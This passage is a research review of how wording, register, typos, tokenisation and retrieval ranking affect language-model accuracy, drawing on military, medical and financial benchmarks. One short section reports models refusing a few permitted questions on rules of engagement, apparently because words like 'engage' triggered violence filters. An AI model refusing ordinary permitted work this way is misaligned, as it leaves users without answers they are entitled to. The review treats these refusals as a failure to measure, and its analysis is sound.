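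The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, ran an unrelated trial also called MilBench. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how three faculty panels gave four models the college's oral examination in February and March 2026. The examiners spoke to the models, asked improvised follow-up questions, and graded them on strategic thinking, communication and use of course concepts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98 on the college's scale, where 4.33 is an A+. ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.2 both averaged 3.38, and Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.28. All four passed without access to the course materials.

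The examiners knew they were grading AI systems, and the conversations differed, so the grades don't isolate the effect of wording. The grades also depend on how the models spoke. Grok lapsed into terse bullet points, which annoyed the panels, and Gemini's voice became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the grades. ChatGPT described an outdated acquisition process as current, the kind of error concept shift causes. Gemini said the concept for all the services together was "multidomain operations", which is the Army's concept. The correct answer was the Joint Warfighting Concept. This mistake looks like missing or confused knowledge of doctrine. Simpler wording would probably not have helped with either question.

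### Rules on the use of force

ARMOR 2025 tests language models' knowledge of the law of war, the rules of engagement (which govern when forces may fire) and the US military's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote its 519 multiple-choice questions from official texts, and people checked the questions. The 20 models with published results scored between 81.1% (Mistral 7B) and 95.4% (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0).

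The correct option often closely follows the official text. In the example on self-defence, it repeats most of a sentence from the rules of engagement. A model could choose it by recognising the sentence, and might do worse if a soldier described the same situation in everyday speech. Johns and colleagues didn't test this. They report that models made the most errors on questions written by GPT and the fewest on those written by Gemini. Phrasing may explain the difference, but GPT's questions may also have been harder in substance.

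Refusals are the most direct sign that military words themselves can cause failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when weapons may fire, and Johns and colleagues suspect that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" set off the models' filters against violence. Refusals were rare, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused three of 519 questions and Llama 3 8B refused six. The benchmark also counts any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some may be formatting errors. Asking the refused questions again with milder synonyms would be an easy way to test whether the wording caused the refusals.

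### Missing reports and harder judgements

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested decisions instead of knowledge. They turned 136 episodes from conflicts since 1945 into scenarios without country names and asked nine models to write a plan as the commander. Three of the nine models also graded the plans, using checklists from military-law experts.

| Model | Legally compliant decisions (%) |
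|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 79.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 38.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0 |

WARBENCH reruns the same scenarios with changed information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40% of the sentences, and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. Replacing 40% of the tactical details with contradictory reports lowered it to 0.48. A human commander would also make worse decisions without knowing where the civilians are, so these drops are weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

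Difficulty has a large effect even when the language stays the same. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models invented planning packets in the format a military staff would receive, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. The models wrote a brief on each packet, and a judge model checked it against 1,257 requirements from planning experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. The test also included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so these results are much closer to the current frontier than most of the others.

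Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document states outright, 49% of those that combine several facts, and 33% of those that need a judgement no document states. All three groups draw on the same packets, so unfamiliar register probably doesn't explain the 25-point gap between the first and last, and a model with a low score may still understand every sentence in the packet. The experts agreed only moderately when they graded briefs, which may account for some of the lost marks.

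### Rewording a military crisis

The closest experiment to a paraphrase test on military content uses models from 2024. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) to advise a president during a fictional crisis over Taiwan, with no limits on what they could recommend.

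The researchers compared recommendations using an embedding-based score that is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. They first checked the score on answers to general questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the text gave 0.17, and changing its meaning gave 0.37. They therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two recommendations differed in meaning.

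They then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and set the models to choose the most likely word at every step. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than random variation at their normal settings did. So an officer could get different advice by phrasing the same briefing differently. The different advice isn't necessarily worse, because the crisis has no established correct response. The experiment also used only one register and didn't compare rewording with typing or scanning errors.

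The lack of a fuller comparison is not surprising. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that only about 2% of studies that benchmark language models concern defence, and most of those deal with cyberattacks or biosecurity. Someone may also have made such a comparison privately. Park and colleagues note that the Army keeps its MilBench closed and that another benchmark, on the work of the US Joint Staff, is open only to eligible government and allied personnel.

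### How large could the effect of military language be?

The existing scores set an upper limit on how much accuracy models lose to military wording. GPT-5 answers 92.2% of Salute-Bench's multiple-choice questions correctly, so a plain-English version could raise its score by at most 7.8 points. The real loss is probably smaller, because some errors must come from missing knowledge. The same reasoning gives a limit of 4.6 points for GPT-4o on ARMOR 2025. For the unadapted Qwen3 8B Base on Salute-Bench, the limit is 28 points, which is too loose to be useful.

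These limits apply only to the kind of text tested, mostly complete sentences from official publications and press offices. Reports that soldiers type in abbreviations could cause much larger losses in performance. Field reports would be a sensible place to start testing because they are similarly terse to clinical shorthand, the hardest register for the probes that Mishra and colleagues tested.

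## Why does unfamiliar wording lead to wrong answers?

Unfamiliar wording can cause errors in at least four ways. Researchers have tested some of these by changing the suspected cause and observing the effect, but the evidence for the others is based partly on correlation or examples.

| Cause | Changes it should make harmful | What researchers have changed directly |
|---|---|---|
| Words break into unfamiliar pieces | Typos, scanning errors, some rare terms | The pieces, while keeping the text the same |
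| The model links a sentence pattern with a subject | Register shift, paraphrases with new grammar | The patterns in a small artificial training set |
| A term is rare, or usually means something else | Terminology shift, register shift | The registers in the training data, but not the frequency of single terms |
| The search ranks the right passage too low | Any rewording of a question to a RAG system | The wording of questions and the order of the results |

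### How a typo breaks up a familiar word

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up an embedding for each one. Most tokenisers build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes (in English, single letters) and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. As a result, common words become single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

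*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a typo changes a word's tokens. Llama 3.2's tokeniser treats "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro", while GPT-4o's splits it into "doct" and "ro". Training adjusted the embedding of "doctor" every time the word came up, but "ct" and "ro" appear in many unrelated words and carry almost no information about medicine.

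A typo can change both a word's letters and how the tokeniser splits it, whereas retokenisation changes only the split. For instance, the model receives "probable" as "prob" and "able" instead of the usual single token. Because the text is identical, any change in the answers must come from the split.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tried this on 20 benchmarks with three instruction-tuned models:

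| Share of the original score kept (%) | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

An unfamiliar split can therefore cause errors on its own, but it is a fairly weak cause, at least for the better models, because this test re-split the whole question, while an ordinary typo breaks up one word. The losses can be larger in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that random splits across 27 languages reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score by 23.8%, Qwen3 8B's by 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B's by 9.9%.

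For numbers, the tokeniser's normal split can itself cause wrong answers. Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Commas in a financial table should produce much the same grouping, so removing them during text extraction may do more harm than it appears to.

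### How models recover words from pieces

When words are split into unusual tokens, models cope mainly by reconstructing the words internally. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed three models text split into single characters and compared the internal state at each character with the embeddings of whole tokens. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches anywhere in the text. At the best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 97% of the tokens in a set of easy science questions.

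The words could be present inside the model without being used, so Yang and colleagues subtracted each word's component from the internal states at its letters. Accuracy fell substantially when they started subtracting in the early layers and hardly at all when they started in the late layers, after the model had presumably used the words. Blocking the early layers from combining letters of the same word lowered both word recovery and accuracy. Because both tests are interventions, they are good evidence that word recovery matters for accuracy.

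Recovery doesn't explain the differences between models, though. On the same questions, Qwen2.5 7B recovered 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Timing may explain part of this, since the Llama model recovered only about a quarter of its tokens in the early layers.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that a model can read re-split text well even when re-splitting greatly lowers its benchmark score. They gave OLMo 2 7B a re-split copy of a passage, told it that the next text was identical, and measured how well it predicted the normal version. Its prediction loss was about 2.5 nats per token without the copy and 0.06 with it, which means the probability it gave a typical next token rose from roughly 8% to 94%. Yet the same model lost over a quarter of its score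 in the benchmark tests. Evidently, it can match the pieces to the words when it only has to copy them, but makes more mistakes when it has to reason with them.

Much of the robustness comes from instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a model to answer requests. Zheng and colleagues found that models without this training produced garbled words such as "haviin" when their input was split into single characters. They propose that both kinds of model treat the odd splits as misspellings, which a model trained only to continue text imitates, while an instruction-tuned model answers in normal English.

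### How much of a typo's harm comes from the split?

Jain and colleagues also compared typos with new splits, which divide the text into different tokens without changing any letters, on 164 programming tasks. OLMo 2 7B failed more often with the new splits than with the typos. This doesn't prove that splits cause most of the harm from typos, because the two changes differed in severity. The re-split prompts contained more tokens. The team also put typos only in the plain-English description of each task and mentions no such limit for the new splits. A closer comparison would pair "doctro", split into "do", "ct" and "ro", with the correct spelling, split into "do", "ct" and "or".

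In TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenisers. One uses the ByT5 scheme, which reads raw bytes. A typo changes a byte or two of its input and leaves the rest of the word unchanged, so it doesn't break a familiar token. If broken tokens caused most of the errors, this model should have been much more robust than the others.

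| Relative accuracy drop on English questions (%) | Byte-level model | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 6 | 14 |
| Letters repeated for emphasis | 11 | 21 |
| Noise (typos, scanning errors, spacing, lookalike letters) | 14 | 15 |
| Colloquial wording | 15 | 16 |
| Abbreviations | 28 | 26 |
| Search-engine style | 40 | 38 |

Reading text as bytes roughly halved the loss from spelling errors and repeated letters. It made no real difference to the loss from colloquial wording, abbreviations or search-engine style, so broken tokens are unlikely to be the main reason these changes of register hurt performance. The result for noise is harder to interpret because some noise, such as a missing letter, removes information that no tokeniser can restore.

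A typo can also cause wrong answers without splitting a word into several tokens, because it can turn the word into a different one. For example, "week" and "weak" each have their own token, but changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly.

These models are small, and the English set has only 40 basic questions, such as the capital of France, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. But model size may matter less than one would expect. Versions with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, all using the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, lost an average of 26%, 26% and 22% across all the changes.

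Splitting should also cause errors on rare technical terms, because the tokeniser breaks them up even when they are spelled correctly. The evidence for this is a correlation that Ghosh and Jyothi found on English science questions. Under random splits, the model was more likely to get a question wrong if its words normally took more tokens, even after allowing for whether the model had answered correctly before the splits. Taken at face value, the estimate means an extra 0.1 tokens per word lowers the odds of a correct answer by about 10%. But questions with long technical words may also be harder, and if the model only just got a question right, any change would be more likely to make it answer wrongly.

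### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

A model can also learn to associate a certain kind of sentence with a certain kind of answer. If the answer to most "Where is X located?" questions in its training data is a country, the form of the question alone is a useful clue. The clue misleads when the same form is used for another subject, or when a question about a familiar subject is worded in a form the model associates with something else.

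Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, created such links deliberately. They took 17 kinds of facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the topic. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 such examples and tested whether each model could still supply Y when the sentence changed.

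They changed the sentence in four ways: replacing key words with synonyms, replacing them with antonyms, filling the pattern with random words of the same parts of speech, and paraphrasing the sentence with a new structure. They ran every version with both the fact's own pattern and one borrowed from another kind of fact.

| Correct answers (%) | 1B, own | 1B, borrowed | 7B, own | 7B, borrowed | 13B, own | 13B, borrowed |
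|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from training | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

On the training sentences, borrowing a pattern lowered scores by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Using antonyms barely lowered scores as long as the pattern stayed the same. The models were clearly using the form of the sentence, and because the researchers had created the link themselves, this is causal evidence that fine-tuning can teach such a shortcut.

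This experiment is weaker evidence that models favor form over meaning, because its sentences gave them little meaning to use. If a sentence says only that Marie Curie "has an association with" something, the answer could be Poland, physics or the Nobel Prize. The sentence's form was often the only clue to which answer was correct in the examples, so a sensible learner would use it.

The results with random words also count against a purely grammatical explanation. The random words kept the same sequence of parts of speech, yet accuracy with the fact's own pattern fell to 24% or less, so the models must have needed some of the familiar words as well. These results suggest that answers like the one in the paper's opening example, where a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", are the exception.

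The paraphrase row is the most relevant to someone who rewords a question. With paraphrases that stayed within the fact's own subject, scores fell by 40 points for the 1B model, 17 for the 7B model and 10 for the 13B model. A bank that fine-tunes a small model with one fixed question form for each type of report would recreate these conditions, and the model might then answer wrongly when analysts use their own phrasing.

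### The same test on released models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behavior in released models, using two tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data that pairs each task with a set of standard templates. One task is to judge the sentiment of tweets, and the other is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Outsiders rarely know which templates a model saw in training, so the team inferred familiarity from the model's answers. They counted a template as familiar for an item if the model answered that item correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if the model answered incorrectly. They then reworded both groups of templates.

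| Correct after synonyms (%) | Tweets, familiar | Tweets, unfamiliar | Inference, familiar | Inference, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85 | 48 | 61 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 44 | 53 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 | 44 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 33 | 84 | 81 |

The gaps look large, but this method of grouping would produce gaps almost regardless of what caused the wrong answers. A template that led to a wrong answer will probably do so again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whether the cause is its grammar, an ambiguous word or its length. The groups also seem tiny. GPT-4o mini's four scores on tweets with familiar templates (for synonyms, antonyms, random words and paraphrases) are all multiples of one eighth, as they would be if the group contained eight items.

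OLMo 2 7B is the only one of these models known to have trained on both tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They also tested no reasoning models. The released models depend on the template to some extent, but these tests can't show that a learned link between grammar and subject is the reason. Such links probably matter little on ordinary exam questions, since new sentence structures alone did little harm in Kostić and colleagues' tests.

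### Rare terms and everyday meanings

A model learns what a term means from the text around it. Each time the term occurs, training adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that it predicts the term and the words around it better. An abbreviation that occurs a hundred times gets a hundred such adjustments, while a common word gets millions.

Common words with a specialist sense have the opposite problem, because nearly all the corrections come from the everyday sense. Suppose that 99% of the uses of "fix" in the training data mean "repair" or something similar, and 1% mean "prevent an enemy force from moving". A question then contains one clue, perhaps the word "battalion", that is 50 times as likely to occur with the military sense. The odds of the military sense are

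(1/99) × 50 ≈ 0.51,

or a probability of about 34%, so "repair" is still the better guess. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the probability to 96%. This is a simplified picture of how a model weighs context, but it leads to a testable prediction: specialist senses should cause more errors in short questions than in full documents, which contain many clues.

Some of the errors described earlier, such as the misread "golden cross", are consistent with this explanation, but individual cases are weak evidence. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ in how often a term, or one sense of it, occurs.

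TokSuite provides indirect evidence. Its abbreviations lowered accuracy by 26% on average, and by about as much for the byte-level model, so the problem is probably what the models had learned about the abbreviations. The English training text came from a collection filtered for educational quality, which presumably contains few clipped search queries. That may be why search-engine style lowered accuracy the most in the table above.

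In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort English web pages by register, then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, with up to 100 billion tokens. The model trained on how-to pages did very well at physical reasoning and sentence completion but barely beat guessing on world-knowledge questions. The model trained on narratives did well on social situations and poorly on science. The news model was surprisingly weak, and the opinion model was surprisingly good. A model trained on the unsorted mixture beat every single-register model, and models trained on some combinations of the best registers did better still.

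This shows that the registers in the training data affect what a model can do. The team never reworded the questions, so it does not show that a model fails when a familiar question is asked in an unfamiliar register. Registers on the web also differ in content. A how-to page is more likely to explain how to unblock a sink than to name the capital of Chad, so the how-to model may have lacked the facts rather than the language.

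Adding discussion forums and speech transcripts to the best mixture lowered the average score. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so these texts replaced more informative ones. But the benchmarks consist largely of exam-style questions and would not have measured any improvement on casual ones. A developer who selects training data by such scores could remove the registers that customers and soldiers use.

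### How the right passage slips down the list

The search program in a RAG system turns the question into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of all the stored passages, and passes the closest few to the model. If rewording the question changes its embedding, other passages may be closer. A passage that ranked third may drop to twelfth, and a model that is given only five passages will not receive it.

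Cao and colleagues found that, with Contriever, typos cut recall in the top five passages by 22.2% in relative terms, but cut recall in the top hundred by only 12.0%. They conclude that the right passages move down the ranking rather than disappear from it.

That is only partly true of Contriever. Recall is higher at one hundred passages to begin with, so the same loss makes a smaller percentage. In percentage points, averaged over the four question sets, the paper's tables give:

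| Loss of recall (points) | Contriever, top 5 | Contriever, top 100 | ModernBERT, top 5 | ModernBERT, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 12.8 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Official prose | 6.7 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Casual wording | 10.4 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 2.4 |

With Contriever, over 70% of the loss remains when a hundred passages are retrieved, so many of the right passages have fallen very far down the ranking. With ModernBERT, between a third and three fifths remains, and casual wording in particular mostly just changes the passages' order. The true losses at a hundred passages may be somewhat larger, because recall counts any passage that contains the answer. If the question is where Paris is, one of the hundred may well mention France without saying that Paris is there.

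The evidence that these lower ranks cause wrong answers is fairly strong. Cao and colleagues found that casual wording did almost no harm when the model answered without a search. They also added a second program that rereads the retrieved passages and puts the most relevant ones first. On PopQA, this raised recall in the top five by 16.6% for reworded questions and 7.4% for the originals, and it improved the answers by 8.5% and 1.8%, respectively. The model and the questions were the same, so the better choice of passages must have produced the gain.

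## How can a benchmark measure each kind of change separately?

A benchmark can separate the effects of rewording, register and terminology by presenting the same facts in several versions that differ in one respect at a time. Documents from a new field cannot separate these effects on their own, because they may simply be harder. No public benchmark seems to combine this design with all the checks it needs, although several include some of them.

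### Is the new field just harder?

Suppose a general-purpose model scores 90 on everyday documents and 72 on defence documents, a source drop of 18 points. If the same model scores 75 on defence documents after training on them, the target drop is only 3 points. The other 15 points probably reflect harder material rather than the change of field, because that gap remains even after the training.

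Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that researchers should report both drops. They write SS for a model's score in its own (source) domain, ST for its score in the new (target) domain, and TT for the score there of a model trained for it:

source drop = SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

The term TT − ST is the target drop. The term SS − TT compares two scores that each come from a model tested in its own domain, so it involves no shift and measures the difference in difficulty. In the example, 18 = 3 + 15.

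Their study covers seven tasks, 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts. The tasks contain only about 180 ordered pairs of domains, so most of the 14,000 shifts repeat the same pairs with different models and training set-ups. The models date from 2023 or earlier. The team fine-tuned the smaller models on one domain and tested them on another. For large models such as GPT-4, they instead created the shift within the prompt, which contained four worked examples from one domain and a question from another.

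| GPT-4, in points | Average drop | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Opinions on particular features of a product or service | 3.1 | 28.9 | 6.9 |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | −0.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

A researcher who tested only the worst case in the third row would report a loss of 28.9 points. No target drop in that row exceeded 6.9 points, so at least 22 of the 28.9 points came from moving to a harder domain.

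The same was true in 12 of 14 combinations of task and model type, where the difference in difficulty accounted for at least 71% of the variation in the source drop. This is partly expected, because that difference is one component of the source drop, but it also means the target drop varied much less. One exception was the best fine-tuned model on product features, which averaged 74.4 in its own domain and 47.2 elsewhere. Its target drop was as large as 32.4 points, so the shift itself seriously hurt its performance.

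Often no one has trained a model for the new field. The substitute that needs the fewest resources is then Calderon and colleagues' method for large models, which asks the defence questions once with four defence examples in the prompt and once with four everyday examples. Four examples teach a model far less than training does, so the measured target drop is probably too small.

Another option is to use a model that someone else has adapted, if the unadapted version is also available. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on defence material and raised its multiple-choice score from 72 to 86, so the target drop on that test is 14 points. Comparing their adapted model with GPT-5 would be useless, because GPT-5 is stronger for other reasons. A third option is to have specialists answer both sets of questions. If they also do much worse on the defence set, that set is probably harder, although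 people and models don't always struggle with the same questions.

Statistical methods can also separate a performance drop into its causes without a second model. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes the drop to three sources: more examples that are hard but familiar, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and unfamiliar examples. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) also searches for subgroups with large losses, which would help a bank whose model does well on average but fails on one type of filing.

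These methods are not ready for raw text. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) suggests applying its method to embeddings for now. Using embeddings is risky for register, because those that Wettig and colleagues tested reflected a page's topic much more than its format.

### The same facts in successive versions

Rewriting avoids the problem of difficulty because the fact and the question stay the same. For example, a benchmark could start with 500 short rules, each with a question such as "When must drivers refuel?", and include several versions of each rule. The scores in this table are invented.

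| Version | Example | Invented score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Drivers must refuel their vehicles before they return to base. | 88 |
| Original with typos | Drivers must refule thier vehicles before they retrun to base. | 87 |
| Paraphrase in the same register | Before returning to base, drivers have to refuel their vehicles. | 86 |
| Target register | Drivers shall complete refuelling of vehicles prior to return to base. | 80 |
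| Target register and terms | Operators shall complete refuelling of vehicles prior to RTB. | 76 |
| Authentic target documents | Real orders with their own questions | 70 |

Rewording lowers the score by 2 points, from 88 to 86. Changing the register then lowers it by 6 points (to 80), changing the terms by 4 (to 76), and changing the content and difficulty by another 6 (to 70). Typos lower the original score by 1 point.

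The benchmark measures the register effect against the paraphrase because every change of register also rewords the text. Measured against the original, the effect would be 8 points, 2 of which come from rewording alone. Using the paraphrase as the baseline also controls for some unwanted side effects. For example, if the model had memorised the original wording, both rewritten versions would lose that advantage.

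The designer has to decide whether to change the question too. In military language, "operator" means a driver and "RTB" means "return to base". If the question still asks about drivers, answering it also requires recognizing that the operators are the drivers. This kind of mismatch may have caused the wrong answers to the lupus question in the medical tests. Both versions of the question are worth testing because a newcomer would ask about drivers, while a sergeant would ask about operators.

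Moving to authentic documents changes the facts, the layout and the number of cross-references as well as the language, so the last 6 points lost have no single cause. To test the effect of language in reverse, researchers can rewrite the real orders in plain English, have experts confirm that the answers still hold, and run the model again. If the score rises from 70 to 80, the language of the orders lowers the score by 10 points, which matches the 6 points lost to register and the 4 lost to terms. If it rises to 84, the artificial staff register was probably milder than the real one.

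### When one change makes another worse

The successive versions correctly measure the combined effect of register and terms, but how much of it is due to each can appear to depend on which is changed first. Suppose the team also tests military terms in ordinary prose ("Operators must refuel their vehicles before RTB"), and the model scores 85 (also an invented score).

| Score (%) | Ordinary terms | Military terms |
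|---|---|---|
| Ordinary register | 86 | 85 |
| Staff register | 80 | 76 |

Military terms lower the score by 1 point in ordinary prose and 4 points in staff prose. Staff register lowers it by 6 points with ordinary terms and 9 with military ones. Together, the two changes lower it by 10 points, but 3 of those arise only when both changes are present, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Such an interaction could easily happen in practice, because an ordinary sentence often contains more clues to the meaning of an unfamiliar abbreviation than a terse order does.

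Finding such interactions requires a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the changes. With three changes (register, terms and typos), each rule needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, and every further change doubles the number. A team with a limited budget could run all eight on a few models and only the successive versions on the rest.

### Checking what a rewrite has changed

A program asked to change only a text's register may also add new terms. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) introduces measures that can detect this by comparing a text x with a reference collection in three ways.

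Vocabulary drift is high when the text uses words that are rare in the reference collection:

V(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log P(w)

The sum runs over the n content words of the text (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and P(w) is the word w's share of all content words in the collection. Suppose one in 10,000 content words is "equipment" and one in a million is "materiel". Replacing "equipment" with "materiel" in a sentence with five content words then raises V by (13.8 − 9.2)/5, or about 0.9.

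Structural drift ignores the words and looks at the sequence of parts of speech:

S(x) = −(1/m) · Σ log P(tagᵢ | the four tags before it)

The sum runs over all m words. "Yesterday, I was surprised by a dog" and "Usually, she is recognized by the audience" have similar structures but few words in common.

Semantic drift covers words that look the same but mean something different, such as "sick" used as praise. The team measured it by comparing a word's embeddings in the text with those in the collection.

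A benchmark can use the original rules as the reference collection. The staff-register version should raise structural drift much more than vocabulary drift, and adding military terms should do the opposite. Using an everyday word in its official sense, such as "fix", should mainly raise semantic drift. The separation won't be perfect, since correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 in Chang and colleagues' data.

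The measures cannot replace testing the model. The team used them to predict how well RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, would do on new kinds of review and new sources of text. For reviews of other products, predictions using all three measures had about half the error of a forecast that assumed no drop. The error fell by only 15% to 19% for reviews from later years and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The measures were also barely better than chance at identifying which items the model would get wrong (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60). They may be even less predictive for large models. When Calderon and colleagues gave such models examples from another domain, the difference in word frequencies between the domains was almost unrelated to the target drop.

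### How strong should each change be?

In the invented results, typos lower the score by 1 point and register changes lower it by 6, but this is weak evidence about which is worse in general. Typos in every second word might lower the score by 20 points. *AgentDiff* addressed this problem by matching its changes on edit distance. That works less well for comparing typos with register changes, because the number of edited characters predicts harm poorly even among typos.

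A benchmark is better if it varies the strength of each change. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) did this with lexical noise, which includes typos and deleted words, in *Noise-Response Calibration*. They raised the probability of damaging each word in steps, ran GPT-5 mini five times at each step, and fitted a line to the results. Accuracy fell significantly on all four of their text datasets, including Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news.

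A register benchmark could use the same procedure, with one official construction per rule at the first step, two at the next, and so on. The result could then be stated as "full staff register lowers accuracy as much as typos in 30% of words". This is easy to understand and doesn't require a common scale for typos and grammar.

A benchmark should use the same answer format for every kind of change. The noise lowered accuracy least on film reviews with two possible labels and most on reviews with five. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest this is because guessing gives 50% accuracy with two labels and only 20% with five, so accuracy can fall further with five.

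### Keeping the right answer right

A rewrite that changes the correct answer makes a good model look fragile, as with the FailSafeQA question that replaced "revenue" with "making money". These errors can be hard to spot. For FLUKE, GPT-4o altered a maths problem about the number of blue birds by replacing the last "blue" with the made-up word "sprat". The sentence still reads well, but no one can tell whether a sprat bird is blue, so Otmakhova and colleagues rejected the altered problem.

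Before anyone relabelled the classification items, annotators judged whether each rewrite was fluent and made the intended change. 93% of the casual rewrites passed, but only 50% of the rewrites that replaced a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix did. The checks cost €7,233, or roughly €1 for each of the 6,800 items in the final sets.

A benchmark on orders or regulations would cost more, because an ordinary annotator may not know that changing "shall" to "should" turns a duty into advice. Two specialists should answer each version without seeing the original. If they disagree on any version of a rule, the team should remove every version of that rule. Otherwise the staff version might have easier rules than the plain one.

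The rewrites should also come from at least two models, plus a sample from people who write such documents for a living. A staff order written by one model may have quirks that make it easier or harder for other models to process. For the medical probes, the average loss was similar with rewrites by Claude and by Gemini, but benchmark designers can't assume this in advance.

Scoring can also distort the measured effect of a register change. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, string matching inflated the apparent harm of casual wording about fivefold. Answers that are numbers, dates or multiple-choice options avoid this problem. When a model judges longer answers, people should check its marks against human marks separately in each register, because the model may also give higher marks to a certain style.

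### Is a six-point drop real?

Suppose the change from paraphrase to staff register produces these results:

| Paraphrase | Staff register | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 390 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 |

The drop is (40 − 10)/500, or 6 points. Because the items are paired, its standard error depends only on the items that changed and the total number of items:

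√(40 + 10 − (40 − 10)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 8.7 points. Treating the two scores, 86% and 80%, as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval from 1.4 to 10.6. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because an item that is hard in both versions no longer adds variance.

Smaller effects take more items to detect. If the first paraphrase loses 25 answers and gains 15, the 2-point drop has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 3-point interaction between register and terms is a difference between two drops, and its standard error would be about 2 points with 500 items and 1 point with 2,000. The step to authentic documents can't use paired items, and with 500 questions in each set, its 6-point difference has a standard error of 2.8 points.

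Asking each question several times helps when a model's answers vary from run to run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to variation in the model's answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, averaging over several answers to each task reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

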